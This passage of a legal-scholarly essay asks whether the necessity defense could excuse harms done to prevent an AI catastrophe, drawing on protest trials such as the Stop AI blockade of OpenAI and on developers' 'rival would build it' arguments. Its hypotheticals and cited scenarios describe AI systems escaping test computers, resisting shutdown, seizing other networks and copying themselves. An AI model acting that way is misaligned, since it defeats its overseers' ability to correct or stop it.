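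Nobody can tell a 51 percent chance from a 49 percent chance here, yet the difference determines whether the measure would be expected to save people or kill them. If the measure would also certainly kill ten people, as the medical chatbot was expected to do, it would need a little more than a 50.06 percent chance of helping to break even. The one-in-a-million figure is no more certain. If the true reduction were one in a billion, a measure that was certain to work would avert eight expected deaths, fewer than the ten it caused.

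No experiment can settle these numbers. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned, but humanity has never gone extinct, so a forecaster who puts the chance at one in ten has no similar record to check it against. A defender of the measure can fairly reply that refusing to act is also a gamble, based on estimates that are no better. That is a good reply to someone who claims to know the measure is useless, but it is much less convincing to the ten people who would die, because they would bear a definite harm on the basis of a guess.

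The same figures show why it matters how soon somebody has to act. Suppose a year's study could reveal whether the measure would help or backfire. The developer would then use the measure only if it would help, which would avert an expected 4,080 deaths (0.51 × 8,000) instead of 160. Waiting would be the better choice even if the delay destroyed nine-tenths of the measure's benefit, since the remaining tenth would still avert an expected 408 deaths. Real studies are rarely this conclusive, and a year in which nobody learned anything would be lost. But when the evidence is close to even and some of it can be improved, waiting is usually better than acting at once unless the chance to act is about to disappear.

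### What experts expect from AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) distinguishes risks that scientists agree exist, risks that they accept as possible but cannot quantify, and risks whose existence they dispute. It places human extinction from AI in the disputed group and notes that most experts who warn about it claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. In a 2022 survey cited in the paper, over a third of researchers who work on language technology agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, which does not mean that they thought it probable.

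Recent views range much more widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, though they do not claim to know when someone will build one. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He did not define the phrase, so his number is hard to compare with an estimate of extinction.

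Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues were more specific about timing in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over the work of improving AI. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill most of humanity in 2030. The scenario is useful for thinking through a fast catastrophe, but it is not evidence that its dates are right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt new methods. They also think that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and would rather make society resilient to many possible outcomes.

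The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same disagreement. Some experts consider a loss of human control implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe it would be. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. They tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that might escape control. The least worried were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

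If change is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a plea of necessity is considerably weaker, because there would be more time to gather evidence, pass laws and negotiate treaties. A catastrophe could still be likely, and one in 2060 could kill as many people as one in 2030. But someone who wants to justify harming people now to prevent a catastrophe must show that it is both near and probable, and both claims are disputed.

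### Whether states must act before they are sure

Druzin and colleagues think governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI's catastrophic risks, despite the uncertainty. They start from the precautionary principle, which many countries endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment and helps define what governments owe people under the right to life.

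The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes asked whether officials knew of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. The risk of an AI catastrophe would rarely meet that standard in advance. But in 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that governments must also guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that they can breach this duty even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must assess the danger from AI and set up rules for licensing and supervising it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly concludes that states must protect humans, as individuals, as communities and as a species, from AI. It relies partly on the ban on genocide, which is a weaker basis because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group and an AI catastrophe could be an accident.

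The argument from the right to life is plausible, but courts have not gone as far as its supporters would like. The UN committee explicitly endorsed precaution in the context of the environment, and international tribunals have not settled whether the principle is a general rule of law. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered a claim that rising seas would make Torres Strait islands uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time for protective measures. Even in human rights law, then, a distant danger can be harder to rely on because something else may still prevent it.

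The law professor John McGinnis objects that the existential threat from AI is not imminent, while the benefits of AI are substantial and certain. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more. His critics can answer that waiting for proof may be fatal, as the spokesman for small island states warned in the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues add that Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of the precautionary principle McGinnis cites, supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein would have regulators choose the cheapest effective protection. That limit is sensible because the need for a margin of safety does not justify every costly measure.

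McGinnis's objection would be much stronger against a plea of necessity than against regulation. A government that requires safety tests acts through law and can repeal the requirement if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Someone who breaks into a laboratory, or knowingly lets a product injure people, asks for an exception to the law, and some of the harm may be permanent. One can therefore consistently think that a one in ten chance of catastrophe obliges governments to regulate AI but does not entitle anyone to hurt people. The duty to regulate would also protect the people who suffer present AI harms. They have a right to life too, and a government cannot fulfil its duty to prevent a future catastrophe by ignoring a foreseeable danger to them.

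### The versions that an AI catastrophe could meet

An AI catastrophe could meet the ordinary requirement of imminence if it had already begun. The engineers whose system will release a deadly virus within a week face such a catastrophe, and their evidence is that the system controls the laboratory and the virus. Under this requirement, the necessity defense covers emergency shutdowns but not a decision to release a flawed product now in the hope of being better prepared for a similar emergency in ten years.

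Present evidence does not meet the Danube case's test for dangers that are distant but inevitable. Experts disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen at all, and even Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that it will follow if someone builds superintelligence, which people can still decide not to do. A developer has particular difficulty meeting the test, because it would have to call the catastrophe inevitable while also claiming that its own work could prevent it. It could argue, as a rescuer might, that the catastrophe is inevitable unless the developer acts, but then it would have to prove that nobody else could prevent the catastrophe.

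The most promising version requires that the last good chance to act is about to pass and that the harm is highly probable if nobody takes it. Suppose that smaller versions of an AI system have repeatedly escaped from their test computers and resisted attempts to shut them down. Outside evaluators have reproduced the results, the developers have found no fix, and on Monday they will connect a far more capable version to networks from which nobody could remove it. Although the resulting catastrophe might take years, a court that followed the reasoning about the dam operator's gate could still treat the need to act on Sunday as immediate.

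The outside evaluators are essential to that case. The International Court of Justice held that a country pleading necessity is not the only judge of whether it has met the conditions, and a company with money at stake has an even weaker claim to be trusted. The evidence should also be about this system and this Monday. A general estimate of the chance of catastrophe this century, whether 1 percent or 25 percent, would be the same on any other day, so it could not explain why someone had to act on Sunday.

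## Lawful alternatives and effectiveness, from climate trials to AI protest trials

Even a near and probable danger may not justify a crime, because a lawful course might deal with it just as well or the crime might do nothing to stop it. Courts have considered these two possibilities most often in trials of protesters, who usually do little damage and say they are preventing a vast harm. Occupying a railway track for an hour is trivial next to a ruined climate, so the comparison of harms strongly favors the defendant. Protesters still lose most of these cases, often before a jury hears the defense.

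### Fake blood in a tax office

In December 1989 about thirty people walked into the Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona. They chanted that American tax money should stay out of El Salvador, whose government was fighting a civil war with American help, and splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet. Police arrested Gregory Schoon and others who ignored orders to leave. At trial, Schoon and two co-defendants raised the necessity defense, arguing that they had acted to prevent more killing. The judge believed their motives were humanitarian but would not consider the defense.

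In *United States v. Schoon* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking one law to protest against something else. Schoon's protest was indirect because he did not object to the law against obstructing a tax office. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters, by contrast, were protesting directly, since they broke the rule they objected to.

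Spilling fake blood in Tucson could not directly stop soldiers from firing in El Salvador. The protest could help only by leading someone in Washington to change the policy, and the protesters did not control that decision. This part of the court's reasoning is convincing. By contrast, a resident who pulls down a house to make a firebreak acts on the danger directly, without first having to persuade anyone.

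The court was less convincing about lawful alternatives. It accepted that an alternative has to be reasonable, so a prisoner need not wait in a burning jail on the chance that someone might rescue him. But where the harm is a government policy, it thought the mere possibility that Congress would change its mind was enough. Congress can always change its mind, so by this reasoning writing another letter would be a lawful alternative even for a defendant who had written letters for forty years.

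The court thus required the protest to be likely to work, but required only that petitioning be possible. There is a good democratic reason for this difference, since people who lose a vote should not be able to treat the result as an emergency. That reason is weaker when the danger has a deadline, because Congress may act too late to prevent the disaster.

### Pipelines, trains and trees

State courts don't have to follow *Schoon*, and Washington's have taken a different view. In October 2016 Ken Ward cut his way into a pipeline facility in Skagit County and closed a valve to stop the flow of Canadian oil. The trial judge did not let him argue necessity. One jury failed to reach a verdict, and a second convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because a jury should have heard the defense. Ward had worked on environmental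 campaigns for decades and said lawful methods had failed. The court thought his experience of successful civil disobedience, together with expert testimony, could persuade a rational juror that his beliefs were reasonable.

Washington's supreme court considered the question in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. The court allowed him to present the defense. Under the court's test, a defendant can show that a lawful alternative was not reasonable by pointing to a history of futile attempts. This test is fairer than the one in *Schoon* because a defendant can meet it with evidence.

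Both decisions concerned what a jury may hear, not whether the protester was justified. Defendants who are allowed to argue necessity may still lose, or win for an unrelated reason. Three activists who closed pipeline valves in Minnesota on the same day as Ward won the right to argue necessity, but in 2018 the trial judge acquitted them before the jury heard the defense, because prosecutors had not proved any damage to the pipeline. A Boston judge did accept necessity that year, for thirteen people who had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline, but prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions.

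Some European climate protesters have won at trial and then lost on appeal. In 2022 a local court in Flensburg, Germany, acquitted a man who had occupied a tree to stop developers from clearing a small wood for a hotel. The judge relied on Germany's necessity provision and on the importance the constitution gives to protecting the climate. The higher regional court in Schleswig set the acquittal aside in 2023, holding that people who want stronger climate policies must pursue them by lawful means. In Switzerland, a judge acquitted twelve activists who had staged a tennis match in a bank to protest its fossil fuel investments. Higher courts reversed that decision, and the supreme court found that the danger was not immediate in the sense the law required.

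English protesters have often relied on defenses other than necessity. In 2008 a jury acquitted Greenpeace activists who had painted a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal plant, after they argued that they were protecting property elsewhere from climate change. Judges now restrict such arguments more. In September 2026 two students who supported Just Stop Oil received suspended sentences for spraying orange paint on a historic Oxford library. According to the campaign, the judge had ruled out the defenses of proportionality and belief in consent before the trial (Just Stop Oil, 2026).

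As the Flensburg case shows, whether a protest in these trials counts as effective depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. A man in a tree stops people from felling it, at least while he is up there, so his protest is effective if the harm is the loss of that tree. But that harm is small, and the authorities may have approved it. Climate change is an enormous harm, but saving one wood makes almost no difference to it. Ward's valve raises the same problem, because closing it stopped some oil for a few hours, and refineries could burn the same oil later.

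A defendant must weigh the act only against the harm it was likely to prevent. Using a small harm to show that the act worked and an enormous one to show that it was worthwhile is cheating, even if nobody intends it. Ward could count a few hours' emissions, plus whatever chance there was that his example would change policy, but not the whole of climate change.

### Whether legal procedures have replaced necessity

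Many criminal law scholars would base the defense mainly on whether lawful alternatives existed and give much less weight to the comparison of harms. They argue that necessity suited a time when hungry, sick or homeless people depended on their neighbors' charity. Elected legislatures now decide how much to spend on each need, and officials decide who qualifies. Someone who occupies a vacant apartment without permission overrides those decisions and may be taking it from a family that has waited longer. Malcolm Thorburn, a legal philosopher, holds that a private person who acts from necessity exercises a power that belongs to the state, and may do so only when no official is available to use it.

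English judges reached a similar result in 1971, after homeless families occupied empty houses owned by a London council. Lord Denning feared that if homelessness excused trespass, necessity "would open a door which no man could shut," and the court ordered the families to leave.

Applied without limit, this argument would nearly abolish the defense, because modern governments regulate almost everything. An innocent prisoner would have to wait for his appeal, however long it took, and a father who stole medicine for his child because the public insurer did not cover it would lose the defense. Nobody thinks a freezing climber must stay outside a cabin because the legislature funds a mountain rescue service, since funding a limited service is not a decision to let the climbers it misses freeze.

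Under a more moderate version, it matters whether lawmakers considered the risk. The father is challenging a decision if the insurer refused the medicine because of its price, but not if the medicine is so new that nobody has decided whether to cover it. It also matters whether the procedure works. A tenant whose application sits on a corrupt official's desk has no effective lawful alternative. In *Commonwealth v. Magadini* (2016), the highest court in Massachusetts took a similarly practical approach to a homeless man who had sheltered in private buildings during the winter. It held that a jury should have considered necessity, because he had evidence that the local shelter would not take him and that he had tried without success to rent an apartment.

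Climate protesters do badly even under the moderate version, since every legislature knows about climate change. AI is a harder case because American lawmakers have heard warnings about extinction but have passed no general law that permits or forbids building a system that could cause it. They may have weighed the danger and chosen to leave companies alone, or they may not have decided yet. This silence would not meet the Model Penal Code's test for legislative exclusion, but it does little to help a protester, because people can still lobby a legislature that has not decided.

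The main reply is that politics may be too slow. Lance Long and Ted Hamilton, in *The Climate Necessity Defense* (2018), argue that judges are wrong to keep the defense from juries when decades of lawful effort have failed to bring emissions under control. The reply is strong when time is short, because a two-year lawsuit can't stop a system that will escape in three weeks. But a judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within days.

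Most protests work, if they work at all, by changing what voters, companies and lawmakers do. If politics is too slow for a letter to Congress to work, it is generally too slow for a blockade meant to influence Congress. A protester can answer that arrests attract attention that letters do not, and the lunch-counter sit-ins are good evidence for this. But the sit-ins succeeded over months and years, as part of a campaign that also used boycotts, lawsuits and legislation. Such disobedience may be admirable, but it speeds up politics rather than making it unnecessary, as an emergency measure would.

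### The farm rescues in *People v. Hsiung*

California's courts considered these problems shortly before the first trial of an AI protester in San Francisco. Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer, co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, whose members enter farms without permission to film the animals and sometimes remove them. In 2023 a Sonoma County jury convicted him of trespass and conspiracy over actions at a chicken farm in 2018 and a duck farm in 2019. A judge later ordered him to pay $191,704 in restitution, according to the Sonoma County District Attorney's *DxE Co-founder Ordered to Pay $191,704 In Restitution* (2025).

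The California Court of Appeal ruled on Hsiung's case on April 30, 2026. The lawyer John Simpson quotes its reasons in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian to assess footage from the farms, and trained teams for vigils, a lockdown and rescues in biohazard suits. Both actions took place during or just before an annual animal-rights conference in Berkeley. The court thought this planning undermined any claim that Hsiung faced an emergency and had no choice but to trespass.

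It also pointed to a lawful remedy in California's penal code, which lets a private person who suspects animal cruelty make a complaint and obtain official action. There was no evidence that Hsiung had used it.

The availability of a lawful remedy seems a better reason to reject Hsiung's necessity defense than his planning. Animals can suffer every day for months, and a rescuer who prepares carefully is less likely to hurt them or anyone else. The surgeons who separated the conjoined twins also prepared carefully. Planning counts against a defendant mainly because it shows there was time to try something legal. If Hsiung had complained and officials had ignored him, the same preparations would have looked much less damaging, though he would still have had to show an emergency.

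The court did reverse two of Hsiung's convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, because the trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on mistake of law. Ignorance of the law is usually no defense, but these two crimes require a specific intent, which a person who sincerely believes that necessity makes a trespass lawful may lack. Hsiung had opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plans were legal. Those consultations had helped defeat his claim of an emergency, but they could also help show his good faith. The court left open whether he had relied on the opinions and whether they were admissible. It upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property, which requires no such intent.

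A sincere mistake of this kind does not make the trespass right. If it did, anyone could gain a right to enter a farm by believing a lawyer who wrongly said it was legal.

### The blockade of OpenAI

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, while OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters was closed, members of Stop AI locked its front doors with a chain and sat down in front of them. One member, Guido Reichstadter, announced that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

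This makes it very hard to argue that the blockade made anyone safer. A chain on an empty building does not slow the training of a model, and on a weekday the staff could have worked somewhere else. The defendants instead told KQED that they were taking their misdemeanor charges to trial to raise awareness, and Reichstadter said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world." The blockades probably attracted more attention than a petition would have, but attention reduces the danger only if it leads somebody else to act, which was also the weakness of the protest in Tucson.

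The Stop AI protesters had a better case than Schoon in one respect, because they obstructed the company they blamed for the danger, while the clerks in the Tucson tax office had very little to do with the war. If the group had cut the power to a training run an hour before it produced an uncontrollable system, they would have acted on the danger directly, and the argument would have depended on whether the danger was real. This would still have been indirect disobedience in the Ninth Circuit's sense, because the protesters had no objection to trespass laws. The distinction in *Schoon* is therefore a poor guide to effectiveness when the target is a private company. It is more useful to ask whether the act would reduce the danger without anyone else's cooperation.

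According to the San Francisco District Attorney, police offered the protesters a lawful alternative, telling them that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The sidewalk was nearly as good a place to be heard, though both the sidewalk and the chain were useless for stopping OpenAI from working.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher who had joined the blockade, was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. A member of the defense team had served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater, hoping he would testify about the dangers of AI. A judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. When the trial began, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to reissue it if the court allowed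 the necessity defense.

The San Francisco District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction on June 9, 2026. The jury found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business interference charge because of First Amendment problems. The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she began her term on August 14 and is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

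Neither the prosecutor's announcement nor the press accounts of the sentence report how Begert ruled on necessity. The verdict doesn't reveal his ruling either, because the jury could have convicted whether or not it was allowed to consider the defense. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert, but judges can admit such testimony for purposes other than supporting a necessity defense. The district attorney described the verdict as rejecting the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end, but the jury's findings on the four charges do not establish that interpretation.

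One of those charges, trespass with intent to interfere with a business, was also one of the two for which Hsiung's mistake about the law could matter. Someone in Kaufmyn's position might therefore argue that she sincerely believed necessity made the blockade legal. She could then be acquitted of that charge without any court deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

Before the trial, Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. If she is right, there is still some time for ordinary politics, though not much. After her sentencing, she said the group was shifting its focus from AI executives to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies." In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Swenson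 (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they sued just after an election in which Democrats calling for AI regulation won back control of Congress.

The suit may fail, but it is lawful, and the plaintiffs are seeking far more than a chain on a door could achieve. If the lawsuit has a one in a hundred chance of slowing the companies down and a blockade has a one in a thousand chance, the lawsuit is ten times as likely to work. Under the Washington approach, repeated failed lawsuits and ignored petitions would gradually strengthen a later protester's claim that no lawful options were left, but they would not show that the next blockade would succeed.

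### Extinction testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026, the judge told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. He could still discuss competition between AI companies. According to SecurityWeek, he testified that the first company to build AI that surpassed humans at many tasks would gain a very big advantage.

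Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial on claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, as KQED's *How to Unscramble an Omelet in Silicon Valley* explained, and did not involve the necessity defense. Musk lost because he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The ruling on Russell's testimony is therefore no precedent for Stop AI, and it does not mean that the judge thought extinction impossible. Evidence has to bear on a question that the court is deciding. In a protest trial, the scale of the danger may become one of those questions if the judge allows the necessity defense. But if the judge has already found that the defendant had a lawful alternative, the defendant would lose even if an expert proved that the danger was real.

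### The alternatives open to developers

A developer that harms people to prevent a catastrophe has more lawful alternatives than a protester does. Kaufmyn could not order OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI can withhold a model without anyone's permission. It can also make its case to governments more easily than a small group of activists can. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) describes a protest in Washington in which police arrested thirteen students who had occupied a building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. A company with such an office cannot easily claim that it has no lawful way to influence policy.

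Swenson notes that some heads of AI companies have publicly supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. A chief executive who believes this can ask for a law that binds every company and, in the meantime, delay their own company's releases. The usual objection is that a rival would go ahead anyway. That may mean delay by one company would not be enough, but it does not show that injuring people would work better.

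Developers also face the problem that defeated the Tucson protesters' defense, which is that the benefit depends on persuading other people. Suppose a company says that releasing a flawed product will earn it money and influence, which it will use to persuade governments to regulate AI. People are injured when the product fails, but the benefit depends on later decisions by legislators, competitors and foreign governments. By contrast, the engineers who cut the power to a laboratory keep the virus inside whether or not they persuade anyone.

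The comparison of harms has to be consistent here too. Like a protester who occupies a tree to protect the climate, the company can claim credit only for benefits it can prove. A release might well teach it how to fix one fault, which is a real but modest benefit. To count preventing extinction as well, the company would have to show that this lesson makes extinction less likely, and by roughly how much.

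*Hsiung* also makes a necessity defense harder for companies. A major release takes months of preparation, usually with legal advice, and the court treated preparation of that kind as evidence against an emergency. The advice might show that the executives acted in good faith, but not that the injuries were necessary. The company could also have used those months to look for a safer test or warn a regulator.

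*Haskell* suggests that a serious necessity claim would need a record of lawful attempts and an explanation of why each one failed. The company might have sought volunteers for a controlled trial, offered to delay if its competitors did the same, and asked for binding rules. If all of these attempts had failed, its claim that it had no reasonable alternative would deserve consideration. A company that had lobbied against those rules could not use their absence as an excuse.

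## What the tests imply for AI developers and governments

The requirement that a defendant not be at fault in creating the danger is the most awkward condition of the necessity defense for AI developers, because several of them have said publicly that what they are building could kill everyone. A company helps create the emergency it may later plead when it lobbies against a safety rule, and does so more directly when it builds the dangerous system.

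### Fault in creating the danger

Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, used the case of a camper to show how badly American law treated people who cause their own emergencies. A spark from the camper's faulty muffler starts a forest fire, and he burns a farmer's field as a firebreak to save a town. A prosecutor charges him with arson for burning the field. Colorado's statute allowed the necessity defense only if the emergency arose through "no conduct of the actor," so the camper would lose it even if he could not have known about the muffler. In other states, the defense depended on whether he was at fault, but the law did not make clear what he had to be at fault about. He might have been careless about the muffler without any reason to expect a forest fire, let alone one that would force him to burn a field.

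Robinson judges starting the fire and burning the field separately. Burning the field was right, and the law should encourage anyone who can do it to do it, including the person who started the fire. Denying him the defense gives him a reason to let the town burn, and it lets the farmer lawfully stop him from burning the field. It also means that if a neighbor helps him burn it, the neighbor acts rightly but the person who started the fire commits a crime.

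The camper should instead be held liable for the earlier act, according to what he intended or knew at the time. If he started the forest fire so that someone would have to burn his enemy's field, he is guilty of intentionally destroying the field. If he only knew this might happen, he is guilty of recklessly destroying it. If he was blameless, he keeps the defense and isn't criminally liable. His liability is the same if somebody else lights the firebreak.

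Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agrees and sees little puzzle, since a person can be blameless at one moment and culpable at an earlier one. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most theorists take a similar view, but the law mostly just bars the defense.

DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, defends barring people from the necessity defense when they culpably created the emergency. He adapts a Massachusetts case in which a drunk man, Joe, drives his bleeding girlfriend to the hospital. Suppose Joe had stabbed her himself. Robinson would imprison him for the stabbing but consider the drive justified. DeGirolami thinks that calling the drive justified ignores what Joe deserves. He would presume that people have no defense if they knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency.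 Defendants could rebut this presumption with evidence that they acted neither knowingly nor recklessly, that their crime was not the direct cause, or that the evil they avoided "clearly and substantially outweighed" the one they chose. He found no state that expressly allowed the defense to someone who had created the emergency on purpose.

Robinson's rule is better for AI because the company that built an out-of-control system is usually best able to stop it, and the law should not give the company a reason to hesitate. The rule is not lenient, since Joe would still face a long sentence for the stabbing.

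The rules also differ in how they treat legal conduct, which generally includes building a powerful AI model. DeGirolami's presumption applies only to people whose earlier conduct was a crime, so it would rarely affect a developer. California requires that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency, even through legal conduct. Robinson's rule would also cover lawful development, but only if the developer was culpable for the harm that followed.

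### Companies that warn about their own products

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed on November 12, 2026 for the four nonprofit groups suing five AI companies, relies heavily on the companies' own words. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites a filing that Anthropic made that week for its planned share sale, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe could do more damage than the whole insurance industry can cover.

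These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk, which bears on whether they were negligent or reckless. In criminal law, roughly, a person is negligent if they failed to notice an unreasonable risk they should have noticed, and reckless if they noticed it and went ahead. A developer that has warned about extinction for ten years can hardly claim it was unaware of the possibility.

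But a warning does not show that the risk was unreasonable. Surgeons warn patients about operations that are worth having. If courts treated a warning as an admission of fault, companies would stop giving warnings, and the public would know less about the danger. A court should look at what the company did about the risk it knew of. Robinson describes a police officer with poor eyesight who decides not to wear his glasses on duty, mistakes a suspect's movement for an attack and kills him. The officer's mistake was sincere, but he is still responsible for it if he knew the risk when he left his glasses off. A developer that knows its models may misbehave and does not watch them closely is in a similar position.

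The company's responsibility for the danger also depends on which danger it pleads. If its own model is escaping, the company built the danger, but if it says it must stay ahead of a reckless competitor, it contributed less directly, perhaps by attracting investors to the field or showing rivals what was possible. That contribution is real but hard to measure, and the company can reply that the competitor would have appeared anyway.

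### The reply that a rival would build it anyway

This is the developers' strongest argument, and they have made it openly. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a calculated bet. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the company had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

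The argument deserves to be taken seriously. A dam operator who refuses to open the gate today saves no one if someone else will certainly flood the valley tomorrow. Likewise, a developer is entitled to compare the world in which it builds AI with the one that would exist if it stopped, which may still have advanced AI.

*Necessity and Other-Defence*, a philosophical paper on self-defense, explains how other people's conduct can change what is necessary. In one of its cases, a car has gone out of control through nobody's fault, and a pedestrian's only means of self-defense is to destroy it with a grenade, which will kill the driver. A bystander can, and will, stop the car with spike strips that will only injure the driver. The paper argues that the pedestrian may not use the grenade, because the bystander's action makes the killing unnecessary. If the pedestrian cannot know that the bystander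 will act, using the grenade is permissible on the evidence available.

The paper is about other people who would prevent a threat, while the developers' argument is about rivals who would create one. But the same reasoning applies to both, and it can count against a developer. If one careful company is already at the frontier, a second that injures people to get there may add nothing. OpenAI accepted this point in its charter when it promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

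A developer also has to show that its presence lowers the risk. Suppose that if it stays out, a rival will build the decisive system, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it competes, it has a 30 percent chance of getting there first with a system that is only half as dangerous. The overall risk falls:

(0.3 × 5) + (0.7 × 10) = 8.5 percent

This assumes that competition does not change how the rival behaves, but a rival under pressure may test its system less. If the race raised the danger of the rival's system from 10 percent to more than about 12.1 percent, the careful company would have made everyone less safe by competing, even though its own system was far safer. Nobody knows the real numbers, and competing could plausibly reduce the overall danger or increase it.

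Courts have been reluctant to accept "someone else would have done it" as a defense to killing, even when that was certain. In July 1995, Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting hundreds of unarmed Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. He said that when he refused, his commander told him to line up with the victims. They would have died whatever he did. In 1997 the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that duress could not be a complete defense for a soldier who killed innocent people. Judge Antonio Cassese dissented, partly because Erdemović could not have saved anyone by dying. Cassese's position is persuasive as an excuse for a man threatened with death. An AI company faces a much smaller threat, the loss of customers and influence, and what its rivals would do is much less certain.

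The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a gentler case. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job at a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. Williams used the case to criticize the view that only consequences matter, but many readers think George should take the job. Even if they are right, it would not follow that George may test the gas on his neighbors to keep his position. Similarly, a careful company has a reason to take part in building AI because a rival would build it anyway. But to justify a particular injury, the company must also show that the injury helps to prevent the catastrophe and that it could not stay at the frontier without causing that injury.

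Anthropic's constitution does not use competition as an excuse. It says that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that the company takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

### An emergency shutdown that harms patients

Suppose 300 hospitals rely on a company's AI service to check drug doses. The company's engineers find that the system has begun taking control of other organizations' computers, including those that run a power grid. They can stop it only by shutting down the whole service. The hospitals will need a day to return to checking doses by hand, and the company expects mistakes during that day to injure about thirty patients and kill two.

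The comparison of harms favors the shutdown, provided the evidence is as good as the engineers think. The danger is imminent in the ordinary sense, because the system is already doing damage. The deaths are a side effect, since the plan would go better if no patient were hurt. Even someone who shares Lyons's view of intentional killing could therefore accept the shutdown. The company is also withdrawing its own service, which is easier to defend than breaking into someone else's property. It might not need the necessity defense, because turning off one's own computers is not usually a crime. A prosecutor would have to argue that the company owed the patients a duty and was grossly negligent toward them.

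The engineers' plan could still fail on two elements of the defense. If the system has already copied itself to computers that the company does not control, the shutdown may injure thirty people without stopping it. If the engineers could disconnect every customer except the hospitals, or give the hospitals an hour's warning without giving the system time to spread, some of the injuries would be unnecessary.

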